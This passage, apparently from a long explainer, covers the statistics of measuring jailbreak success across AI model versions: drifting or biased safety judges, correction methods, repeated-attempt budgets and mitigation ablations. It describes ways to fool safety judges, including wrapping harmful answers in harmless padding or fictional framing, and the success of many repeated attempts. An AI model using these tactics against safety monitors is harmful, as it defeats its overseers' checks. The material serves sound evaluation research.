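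2. During monitoring, the judge scores a sample of the product's new answers. A first alarm goes off if these scores fall too far.
3. After every fifth new answer, the current judge re-scores a randomly chosen anchor. A second alarm goes off if its gap to the human scores has moved away from the baseline.
4. If the second alarm goes off first, or within a set number of answers after the first, the test blames the judge. If only the first goes off, or the second comes too late, it blames the product.

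The anchors are old answers with fixed human scores, so a worse product can't affect them. Only a change in the judge can alter the gap between its scores and the human scores.

The second alarm works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets repeatedly that the judge has changed. For a bet that it has become harsher, the gambler's money after n anchors is

(1 + λ₁(q − g₁)) × (1 + λ₂(q − g₂)) × … × (1 + λₙ(q − gₙ))

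where q is the baseline gap, gᵢ is the gap on the i-th anchor, and λᵢ is the size of the bet, chosen using only earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, each factor averages 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit. The chance of ever reaching $100 is then at most 1 in 100. Li runs ten such bets, one in each direction for five quality ratings, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm to 10% at most.

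This guarantee holds however often the company checks the results, which isn't true of an ordinary significance test. When Li repeated an ordinary test after every anchor, it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

Li tried the method on a dataset of chatbot answers and a dataset of summaries. When a newer, slightly more lenient Gemini model replaced the judge, the test detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. It never attributed the change to the product, but that is partly because the first alarm responds only to falling scores, which a lenient judge doesn't cause. Li therefore also gave the original judge a stricter prompt. With 200 anchors and a long enough wait for the second alarm, the test attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries.

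In half of those runs the product had also got worse, and Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict. So the test can show that the judge changed without showing that the product stayed the same. It also needs enough anchors. With only 50, re-scored a quarter as often, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs where the judge had been artificially changed.

The method depends on the human scores remaining a valid standard. If people's idea of a good answer changes, or a company redefines what counts as harmful, someone has to label the anchors again. The method is also less likely to detect a change in the judge that affects only one topic.

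### Applying this to attack success

The same designs can be used for harm, because they require only fixed answers and two judges, but the sizes of the shifts found on quality tasks don't carry over. Zhang and Yang found that the result could change completely even between two quality tasks. The Mistral judge that gave almost every proposal the same score could still distinguish good code reviews from bad ones. Rewording the prompt also restored some of the variation in its proposal scores. Evaluators therefore need to check a new judge on harmful requests, with the exact prompt they plan to use.

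They will probably also need more answers than the quality studies suggest. Sunkavalli calculates that re-scoring 20 essays would usually detect four of the five version changes, and that detecting the smallest would take about 100. Essay scores run from 0 to 1,000, so a small shift in scoring shows up in each essay, but it is much harder to see in verdicts of success or failure. If a new judge changes 7% of verdicts, a sample of 20 answers will contain only one or two changed verdicts on average.

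Human labels are also worth the cost because re-scoring shows only that two judges differ, not which of them is closer to the right standard.

### What to store

An evaluator can measure drift later only if they kept the records. The most important record is the full text of every answer, including failed attempts, because a new judge may count some of them as successes. If a test saved only the answer that the old judge scored highest, re-scoring will miss any successes among the discarded answers. Some of these answers are dangerous, so the evaluator has to restrict access to them.

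The record should include the judge's exact model version, the provider's fingerprint if there is one, the full scoring prompt and the settings. It should also include the judge's raw output, its final verdict, and the code and threshold used to get the verdict from the output. For example, someone who had the separate ratings for refusal, specificity and convincingness from the scoring formula above could apply a new threshold without running any judge again. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend recording which saved answers each judge received, a detail that is uncertain in their own comparison.

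The record should also include outputs that the software couldn't read. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points between the first round and the final verdict. But when the software couldn't read a first-round verdict, it defaulted to answer A, and the researchers hadn't saved the raw text or recorded when this happened. They therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate and how much came from the unreadable verdicts.

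## Judge errors that differ between versions

Scoring both versions' answers with one unchanged judge avoids judge drift. Measured attack success can still show a false fall if the judge makes different mistakes on each version's answers (differential judge error).

### How one judge gives two different rates

Let TPR (true positive rate) be the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR (false positive rate) the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If the attacker gets one answer per goal, the judge will report

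measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that attackers beat equally often, 50% of the time. The judge is right about 80% of each system's answers, yet it reports a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. Only one pair of error rates fits each system:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes caught (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
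| Failed attacks counted as successes (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy | (76 + 84) / 2 = 80% | (90 + 70) / 2 = 80% |
| Measured rate | 38 + 8 = 46% | 45 + 15 = 60% |

If B were the old version and A the new one, the evaluator would report a 14-point fall in attack success that never happened. Testing more goals would make the evaluator more confident in this false result without correcting it.

The outcome is different when TPR and FPR are the same for both versions. The formula then gives

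measured fall = (TPR − FPR) × true fall

The difference TPR − FPR is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A judge with the same error rates on both versions therefore makes a fall look smaller in percentage points, but can't make a fall appear where there was none. It can still badly distort ratios. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes. If the true rate drops from 20% to 2%, the measured rate drops from 22% to 6.7%. A tenfold improvement then looks like a threefold one, because nearly three-quarters of the new version's measured successes are false alarms.

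### Why a judge's errors depend on the version

Some models answer in ways that lead judges to make errors. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of giving safe answers, which two different judges often misclassified as harmful. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models.

A change in the style of answers can be enough to change a judge's error rates. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 human-labelled answers, half of them harmful, in other styles. A person relabelled the rewritten answers and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. Four safety judges then classified each set. The table compares their results on the original answers and on the versions rewritten as stories. The last two columns apply the formula above to the published error rates.

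| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original | Harmful answers missed, story | Success rate it would report, original | Success rate it would report, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 55% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 30% | 17% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 55% | 47% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 54% | 58% |

The true rate is 50% throughout. If a new version gave the same harmful help in a more literary tone, an evaluator using the HarmBench classifier would see a 16-point fall, while one using LLaMA Guard would see a small rise. Each set had only 50 harmful answers, so the largest increase, 24 points, comes from 12 answers.

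Harmless padding had an even larger effect. WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original answers, but it missed every harmful answer when the researchers put harmless text before and after it. The researchers added the padding to attack the judge, but a model version that surrounds its answers with safety advice might have some of the same effect by accident.

Small general-purpose models seem especially prone to this kind of error. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight judges sorted answers from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B to the same 900 attack prompts into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. One judge, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled none of Gemma's answers as compliant, while the study's reference judge labelled 128 as compliant. The two judges still agreed on 78% of the answers, but the reference judge classed 72% as refusals, so a judge that labelled every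 answer a refusal would have agreed with it almost as often.

It labelled most of the answers it missed as "evasion". The scoring instructions defined evasion partly as retreating into fiction or an educational overview, and several attacks ask for harmful content in those forms. The reference judge marked 26 of Qwen2.5's fictional answers as compliant, and two of the small judges missed all of them. A third small judge, Qwen3-8B, recognised 8 of 10 compliant answers when the attack used a more direct technique, but only 53 of 152 over all techniques. A judge's TPR is therefore an average over the kinds of answer it receives. Suppose it catches 95% of direct harmful answers and 40% of fictional ones. If the fictional share of harmful answers rises from 10% to 50% between versions, its TPR falls from about 90% to 68%, even though its detection rate for each kind of answer is unchanged.

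Bin Safi suggests printing how often a judge used each label. This takes almost no effort and would reveal a judge that never assigns the label "compliant", but it wouldn't reveal smaller differences in the judge's errors between versions.

Judge errors that differ between versions can also hide an improvement. *SARSteer*, a defence for models that take spoken input, steers the model towards refusing harmful requests. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a model judge's verdicts on 500 answers with those of people who didn't know which model or defence had produced each answer. The judge wrongly flagged 43 safe answers and missed 3 unsafe ones. All 43 opened with a clear refusal and then gave harmless related information, such as why the request was dangerous. The paper concludes that its defence works, if anything, better than the judge's scores suggest. That follows if most of the 43 came from the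 defended model, which seems likely for a defence that produces refusals.

### Checking judges against people

Agreement between several judges is weak evidence that their errors don't differ between versions, because the judges may all make the same mistakes. All eight of Bin Safi's judges found less compliance in Gemma's answers than in Qwen2.5's, by 0.8 to 6.6 points. Human labels on a sample, weighted to represent all 900 answers, put compliance at 28% for Gemma and 27% for Qwen2.5. The samples were too small to show whether the judges were wrong, because the difference between the human-labelled rates has a margin of error of nearly 20 points.

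*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the largest audit here, ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. People rated 6,642 of the answers (the paper gives 6,442 in one place) from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more, meaning at least partial compliance, counted as harmful. The audit also compared these labels with the verdicts of four commonly used judges on 2,746 of the rated answers, half of them labeled harmful.

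Many judges did little better than guessing, and their accuracy depended on the model under attack. For undisguised requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Adjusting the judges' thresholds didn't solve the problem. For Llama-3.1-8B's answers, one judge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing.

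This poor result is partly due to how the researchers chose the answers. To save labelling effort, they showed people only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are the easiest answers to judge. People considered only 1,437 (22%) of the flagged answers harmful, although the paper mistakenly gives 78% for this group. The audit is therefore good evidence that flagged answers need checking. It can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT passed as safe. For the same reason, it can measure the other judges' misses only among answers that StrongREJECT flagged.

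Judges look much better on less selective samples. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best, JADES, splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. On a set of 400 answers that included refusals, it was 92% accurate with a false positive rate of 5.8%. On a set of 330 without refusals, it was 95% accurate with a false positive rate of 3.9%. Only 73 of the answers in the second set were real successes, and although the JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate on that set, more than a third of the answers it flagged as successes were failures.

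All 330 answers in that set came from one model, so they can't show whether the judge's errors differ between models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* covered several models but no special defences, which it warns may make judging even harder. One defence, for example, trains a model to answer unsafe requests with meaningless text.

A more useful check is to test whether the comparison between models holds under human labels. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether failures correlate more closely between two models built on the same pretrained model than between two built on separately pretrained ones. They worried that a judge might repeat the same mistake on near-identical answers and so exaggerate the similarity. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models, without knowing the judge's verdict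 or which model had written each answer. The correlation was 0.203 higher for models with a shared origin by the judge's labels, and 0.156 higher by the human labels (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). The judge may have exaggerated the effect, but the human labels confirmed its direction.

An evaluator can do the same with two versions by mixing their answers, hiding which version wrote each one, and having people label a random sample from both. The labellers need their rules in advance. Bin Safi had to decide after labelling began how to classify answers that give the opposite of what the attacker wanted, such as advice on protecting card data when the request was for help stealing it. Classifying these as evasions instead of refusals raised one judge's non-refusal rate by 8.9 points.

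### Three ways to correct the measured rate

Human labels can also correct the attack success rate that a judge measures on unlabelled answers. The simplest method multiplies that rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are real successes, so it needs labels only for flagged answers. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, this correction moved an attack from the highest success rate to the lowest. That attack sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a prompt per request, which gives the judge many chances to wrongly flag an answer as a success.

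Scaling by precision corrects for false alarms but not for missed harms. In the example, it gives 38% for system A and 45% for system B, so half of the false 14-point difference remains.

The Rogan-Gladen correction deals with both kinds of error by solving the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is (46 − 16) / 60 for system A and (60 − 30) / 60 for system B. Both equal 50%, as they should. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges. The method needs human labels for enough real successes to estimate TPR and enough real failures to estimate FPR.

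The price is more uncertainty. For large samples, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − t)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + t² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

where m is the measured rate from n answers, t is the corrected rate, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes. Judging more answers shrinks only the first term. The denominator also magnifies every error: the margin of error is divided by J, so a judge with a J of 0.2 makes it five times as wide.

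Prediction-powered inference doesn't estimate TPR and FPR at all. People label a random sample of the version's answers, and the evaluator works out how far the judge's rate on that sample is from theirs:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + (people's rate − judge's rate) on the labelled sample

For system B, the judge would flag about 60% of the labelled answers and people would flag 50%, so the correction is −10 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, correcting this way is always at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen. They also study a tuned version, PPI++, which relies less on the judge when the judge is poor. For yes-or-no verdicts and many judged answers, PPI++ amounts to estimating the share of real successes separately among flagged and unflagged answers, then weighting each share by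 how often the judge gives that verdict. It therefore counts the harmful answers the judge missed, which scaling by precision leaves out.

The next table applies these methods to the example, with B as the old version and A as the new one. The true fall is zero. The table assumes 400 human labels in total, all correct, and enough judged answers that only the labels contribute to the uncertainty.

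| Method | Who or what gets labelled | Estimated fall | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Nothing | 14 points | Almost 0 |
| Scaling by precision | 200 flagged answers per version | 7 points | ±4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, old version's error rates for both | 400 answers from the old version | 23 points | ±3 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 200 answers per version | 0 points | ±13 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 200 answers per version | 0 points | ±9 |
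| PPI++ | 200 answers per version | 0 points | ±8 |
| Human labels alone | 200 answers per version | 0 points | ±10 |

The methods with the narrowest margins of error give the wrong answer. Rogan-Gladen with separate error rates is right on average, but here it is less precise than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge equally accurate on successes and failures, the method becomes worthwhile when the judge is right more than about 85% of the time if the true success rate is 50%, and more than about 93% of the time if it is 10%.

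Interval widths can differ more between methods in practice. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on people's choices between answers from pairs of chatbots, using 10% of each dataset as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with ordinary prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen.

### Why the old version's labels may not fit the new one

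A developer who paid for labels on the old version will want to reuse them, but each method then assumes that something stays constant between versions. Scaling by precision assumes that a flagged answer is as likely to be a real success as before, which is false whenever the true rate changes. With the judge described earlier (TPR 90%, FPR 5%), precision drops from 82% to 27% as the true rate falls from 20% to 2%. Using the old precision would give an estimate of 5.5% for the new version instead of 2%.

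Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error is the same for both versions. Reusing the old version's correction for the new version shifts both attack success rates by the same amount, so the measured fall doesn't change.

Rogan-Gladen can cope with a change in the true rate, as Lee and colleagues show, but only if TPR and FPR stay fixed. When they don't, the error in the new version's corrected rate is

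[true rate × (change in TPR) + (1 − true rate) × (change in FPR)] / (old TPR − old FPR)

where the true rate is the new version's. In the example, both TPR and FPR are 14 points lower on the new version, so the error is −14 / 0.6, or −23 points. The correction makes the false fall larger than it was in the uncorrected scores.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this failure in real data, though on exam questions rather than attacks. Qwen 2.5 7B represented an existing model with labelled answers, and Gemma 3 12B represented a new model without labels. Two judges read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. When the judges' error rates on Qwen were applied to both models, the Rogan-Gladen correction estimated that Gemma was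 33 points less accurate with one judge and 22 points less accurate with the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The judges had recognised at least 97% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's.

Labels from both models only partly fixed the problem. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead in biology, but its estimated gap of 13 to 15 points was about three times the real difference. Rogan-Gladen with separate error rates gave intervals too wide to be useful.

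Fiedler recommends reporting TPR, FPR and J for each model, along with an interval for the difference in J. If that interval excludes zero, the evaluator shouldn't share labels between the models. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero and the two models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma behind by 6 to 9 points. The intervals for that gap excluded zero.

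New labels for the new version are therefore hard to avoid, but they are least informative when that version is very robust. At a true rate of 2%, a random sample of 200 answers contains about four real successes, too few to estimate TPR. Labelling more flagged answers improves the estimate of the judge's precision, but the harmful answers the judge missed are among the unflagged ones. If people check 200 unflagged answers and find no real successes, up to about 1.5% of the unflagged answers could still be harmful, which is nearly as large as the 2% rate the evaluator is trying to measure.

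## How much of a fall could be chance

Two tests of the same version rarely give the same attack success rate, even when the attackers' effort and the judge stay the same, because each test depends partly on chance. The evaluator draws one of many possible lists of goals, the attacker's search happens to find some attacks and miss others, the model gives one of many possible answers, and the judge might score the same answer differently a second time.

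The usual summary of this uncertainty is the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured value and the value that endless repetition would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for tests of language models. If two versions face separate lists of n₁ and n₂ goals, and attackers reach shares p₁ and p₂ of them, the standard error of the fall is

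√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error of the fall. For success rates of 44% and 12% on 200 goals each, the standard error is 4.2 points and the margin is about 8. The 95% interval for the 32-point fall in the invented example is therefore about 24 to 40 points, so chance can't explain all of it.

It is harder to tell how much of the fall is due to the mitigation. The mitigation effect in that example was 6 points, which is smaller than the margin of error. Measuring the effect directly doesn't help much. If attackers tried 200 goals on the twin without the mitigation (36%) and 200 on the new version (30%), the margin of error would be 9 points, so a useful mitigation could look harmful by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point effect at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator would need about 960 goals per version.

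### Using the same goals for both versions

Most evaluators attack both versions with the same goals, and this lets them use a more precise formula. Let b be the number of goals that attackers reach only on the old version, and c the number they reach only on the new one. The fall is (b − c)/n, and for large n its standard error is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

Goals that attackers reach on both versions, or on neither, drop out of the comparison. Miller calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra data, only a record of the result for each goal. The comparison also works for adaptive attacks, because the goals have to match across versions but the prompts don't.

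Comparing the two versions goal by goal reduces the margin of error more when their results differ on fewer goals. Suppose attacks reach 72 of 200 goals (36%) without the mitigation and 60 (30%) with it. If 12 goals were reached only without the mitigation and none only with it, the margin shrinks from 9 points to 3, and the 6-point effect is clear. If 32 were reached only without it and 20 only with it, the margin is 7 points and the effect could still be zero.

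Many of these changes from goal to goal are due to chance. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plain harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random choices). A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label. At a fixed temperature of 1.0, 13% to 24% did so within five runs.

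Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found larger swings with actual jailbreaks. They collected ten answers to each of 10,329 attack prompts from each of 20 open models, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. Most prompts scored the same every time. But for nearly one in five, the ten answers included both the lowest possible score and the highest, and for about a quarter the gap was at least 0.75. (The paper doesn't say which of the models these shares refer to.)

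An evaluator who tests such a prompt once on each version may see a success turn into a failure even though nothing has changed. Flips in opposite directions mostly cancel, so this doesn't mean the overall rate could be off by 20 points, but the flips do widen the margin of error. Borderline requests contribute most of them. Larsen found that requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, with 89% falling below the study's stability threshold, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests.

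Even with the temperature set to zero, Larsen saw 5% to 12% of requests change label, partly because of tiny differences in computer arithmetic and partly because of the judge. Miller also advises against setting it to zero because that changes the behaviour under test. It is better to average several answers per goal. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points between two models with one answer per question, and 7.5 points with ten.

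Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise in comparisons between more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests of ability such as programming and mathematics. Once the results were paired, the randomness of the answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On a programming test with 164 questions, two models that each got about half of them right had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing or averaging alone lowered this to 8 points, and using both lowered it to between 2 and 4.

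I expect smaller gains for attacks. Pairing helps when the same questions are hard for both models, but two versions can have quite different weak spots, as Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 did. Averaging measures how often a single attempt works, so an evaluator who counts a goal as reached when any of 50 attempts works would have to repeat all 50 to get a second measurement.

### Attempts on one goal are not separate evidence

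Repeated attempts at the same goal can make a success rate look more precise than it is. Suppose an evaluator makes 50 attempts at each of 200 goals, and 1,000 of the 10,000 attempts succeed. Treating the attempts as independent gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. But if all the successes come from 20 goals on which every attempt succeeds, the evaluator effectively has only 200 independent results, and the standard error is 2.1 points, seven times as large.

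Statisticians call such groups of related results clusters. The simplest remedy, when every goal gets the same number of attempts, is to work out one success rate per goal and then treat the goals as the data:

standard error = √(variance of the goals' success rates / number of goals)

Miller compared ordinary and clustered standard errors on real tests. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34, about three times as large.

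Rewordings of one request form a cluster too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling. It repeatedly draws questions at random from the list, each with all its rewordings, and recalculates the result to see how much it varies. By the same logic, JailMeter's 660 attacks, built from 60 requests, contain much less information than 660 unrelated attacks would.

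### What the ordinary interval leaves out

An ordinary confidence interval accounts for more than chance in the choice of goals. If each goal gets its own search, answers and ruling, chance in these steps adds to the variation between goals, which the formula measures. The interval does not include chance in anything all the goals share, because that moves every result in the same direction.

| What varies by chance | What the interval covers | What it leaves out |
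|---|---|---|
| The goals | Random draws from a wider set | A hand-picked list that doesn't represent that set |
| The attacks found | A fresh search for every goal | One attack, found once and used for every goal |
| The model's answers | Separately sampled answers | A setting, such as temperature, that affects them all |
| The judge's rulings | Slips on single answers | A judge or scoring prompt that is strict or lenient throughout |

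Chance in the attack search can produce a large apparent fall in attack success. Suppose an attacker looks for one disguise that works on many requests, and the search is equally likely to find a disguise that works on 40% of goals or one that works on 10%. If an evaluator runs one search against each of two identical versions, there is a one in four chance that the old version gets the 40% disguise and the new version gets the 10% one. The evaluator would then report a fall of about 30 points, plus or minus 8. Testing more goals would reduce the 8-point margin but would not correct the 30-point error.

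It isn't clear how large this effect is in real tests. Maple and colleagues say attack success rates are hard to reproduce partly because of randomness in attack generation, the model's answers and the automated scoring, but they don't measure the attack randomness. In the adaptive attacks on 12 defences described earlier, the researchers ran their search only once per case.

The evidence about judges is better. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models score 141 answers from a safety benchmark, using several wordings of the scoring prompt. Differences in overall strictness between judges accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the average score. Another 17% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers, and 12% from judges reacting differently to the wording. In this study and a second one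 on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so accurate margins of error would be two to three times as wide.

Those figures are for a single score. When the same judge scores both versions, some of its strictness cancels out of the difference, so the margin of error on a fall should widen less. The differential judge error discussed above doesn't cancel. Three judges are also very few for estimating how much judges vary. Still, averaging over judges seems worth the cost. Messing projects that three judges with three prompt wordings would halve the standard error, at nine times the cost of one judge with one wording.

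A null test catches several of these problems at once. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes one, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. An evaluator of attacks could test the old version twice, with a completely new search the second time. If the two results differ by 10 points, a 10-point fall on the new version is weak evidence of a real improvement. The test won't reveal a judge that is too strict, because the judge would be equally strict both times.

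### When no attack succeeds

The formula breaks down if attackers never succeed. It gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator were certain that the version is unbreakable. The right question is how high the true rate could be without making a clean result surprising. With n independent trials, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of

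p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

No successes in 300 trials is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1%. At a 1% rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%, as in the earlier table.

This holds only if the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are 50 attempts at each of six goals, the evaluator learns a fair amount about those six but little about others. Even if attackers reach none of the six, they might still be able to reach 39% of all such goals within 50 attempts.

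A fall to zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose attackers succeed in 3 of 300 trials on the old version and in none of 300 on the new one. If the versions were equally robust, all three successes would be against the old version about one time in eight.

### How the attempt budget changes a fall

With enough attempts, even very simple attacks work. Chouldechova and colleagues showed this by repeatedly sending undisguised harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 chat models. They used 100 requests and 49 combinations of sampling settings, with 49 answers for each combination.

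On the larger model, a single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all the settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the temperature. At high temperatures, the model became less likely to comply with some requests, while others went from practically no chance of success to a small one. These changes cancelled out in the average for a single attempt but not over 49 attempts, because a small chance of success on each attempt adds up. A developer who lowers the default temperature between versions could therefore reduce the success rate of persistent attackers without changing the average chance per attempt.

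Chouldechova and colleagues then took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. In that comparison, plain requests succeeded 31% of the time on the smaller Llama 2 chat model, with one attempt each. With 50 attempts each at a temperature of 2.0, Chouldechova and colleagues got 83%. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on this model, and most had scored below 60%. These results are only roughly comparable, because the judges were different, many of the 160 requests weren't clearly harmful, and 50 attempts give a judge 50 chances to mistake a failed attack for a success. But they suggest that much of the success of seemingly clever attacks may come from repetition, so plain repeated requests are a useful baseline to run on both versions.

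A large budget can also hide a real improvement, as in the earlier example of a mitigation that cuts the chance of success per attempt from 2% to 1%. The next table adds margins of error to that example, assuming 200 separate goals for each version. The table's largest budget, 392 attempts, comes from the published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized.

| Attempts per goal | Old version | New version | Fall | 95% margin |
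|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 1 point | ±2.4 |
| 69 | 75% | 50% | 25 points | ±9 |
| 392 | 99.96% | 98% | 1.9 points | ±1.9 |

With one attempt there are too few successes to compare, and with 392 there are too few failures. At 392 attempts, the evaluator would expect the attack to fail on none of 200 goals against the old version and on about four against the new one. The mitigation is equally effective in all three rows, but only the middle row shows the improvement clearly. When success rates are close to 0% or 100%, a finding of "no significant difference" reflects the attempt budget more than the mitigation.

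The number of attempts attackers need depends less on this choice. They would need 35 attempts to reach half the goals on the old version and 69 on the new one, which correctly shows that their work has doubled.

### Predicting success at larger budgets

Evaluators can rarely make as many attempts as a determined attacker, so they extrapolate from shorter tests. Best-of-N is an attack that tries many randomly altered copies of a prompt, and earlier studies had described its success with a power law. Under that law, the share of goals still unreached after N attempts would shrink in proportion to N^(−ν), with a fixed exponent ν, so a short test would be enough to predict the result of a long one.

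In *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), the power-law exponent for attacks on small open models rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. Doubling the attempts lets the attack succeed on 7% of the remaining goals if the exponent is 0.1, and on three-quarters of them if it is 2. A power law fitted to a short test can therefore make a version look much more robust against long attacks than it is.

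Biroli's alternative model assumes that each request has its own chance of success per attempt, and that the logarithms of these chances follow a bell curve. When fitted to at most 100 altered copies of each request, it predicted the share of requests with no successful attempt after up to 10,000 copies to within a factor of about 1.2. A power law's predictions were off by a factor of 1.4 to 20.

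Other researchers had reported that attack success speeds up at very large numbers of attempts. Biroli attributes this to the list of requests being finite. Once attackers have succeeded on nearly every request, the curve describes only the hardest one left. In one case, this happened after roughly 100 attempts, with a list of 400 requests. A comparison of two versions at that point covers only a handful of requests, however long the original list was.

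The evidence comes from five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly from an attack that adds noise inside the model, which outsiders can't do to a commercial system. The main judge was also inaccurate. In a human audit of one model's answers, only 14% of the answers it flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. The predictions also held with the stricter judge, so the shape of the curve seems more trustworthy than its height.

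When some goals are harder than others, the number of attempts can change which version looks safer. Suppose every attempt on the old version has a 1% chance of success. On the new version, the chance is 3% for half the goals and 0.01% for the other half. With 10 attempts per goal, attackers reach 10% of goals on the old version and 13% on the new one, so the new version looks slightly worse. With 392 attempts per goal, they reach 98% on the old version and 52% on the new one, so the new version looks far better.

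Evaluators can avoid choosing a single budget by reporting the success rate at many of them, and this doesn't require separate tests. If H of G independent attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that N attempts picked at random from those G would all have failed is

C(G − H, N) / C(G, N)

where C(m, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from m. Subtracting this from 1 and averaging over the goals gives the success rate for any budget up to G. For an adaptive search, where each attempt builds on the last, the evaluator can instead record the attempt at which each goal first fell.

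## Switching one mitigation on and off

Testing more goals and making more attempts narrows the margin of error on a fall in attack success, but doesn't identify which change in the model caused it. To measure the mitigation's contribution, an evaluator has to test the same model with and without it. The evaluator gives attackers an equal budget to develop attacks against each version and scores all the answers with the same judge. The difference between the two success rates is the mitigation effect.

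The evaluator still needs to check the judge, because a mitigation can change the style of the answers and so change the judge's errors. If the attackers are people, the evaluator can randomly assign them to the two conditions so that the best attackers don't all end up in one. The model also has to stay the same throughout the test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials of how AI affects people's performance, lists model updates during a study among the threats to the study's conclusions.

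### Why filters are easier to test than training

A developer can simply turn off a filter, so the experiment costs little more than a second round of attacks.

Safety training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so the developer has to train a second model without it. If the safety training comes late in the process, the developer can return to a copy saved before that stage and repeat only the rest. Models trained in the same way also differ by chance, so comparing one model with safety training to one without it can't fully separate the effect of that training from random variation.

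The earlier comparison of Llama 3.3 70B with MetaSecAlign, the same model after extra safety training, is close to this design.

### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One filter checks the user's prompt, and another checks the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off. Anthropic put both on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and invited 405 people to attack the system, with bounties of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but no report answered all ten target questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

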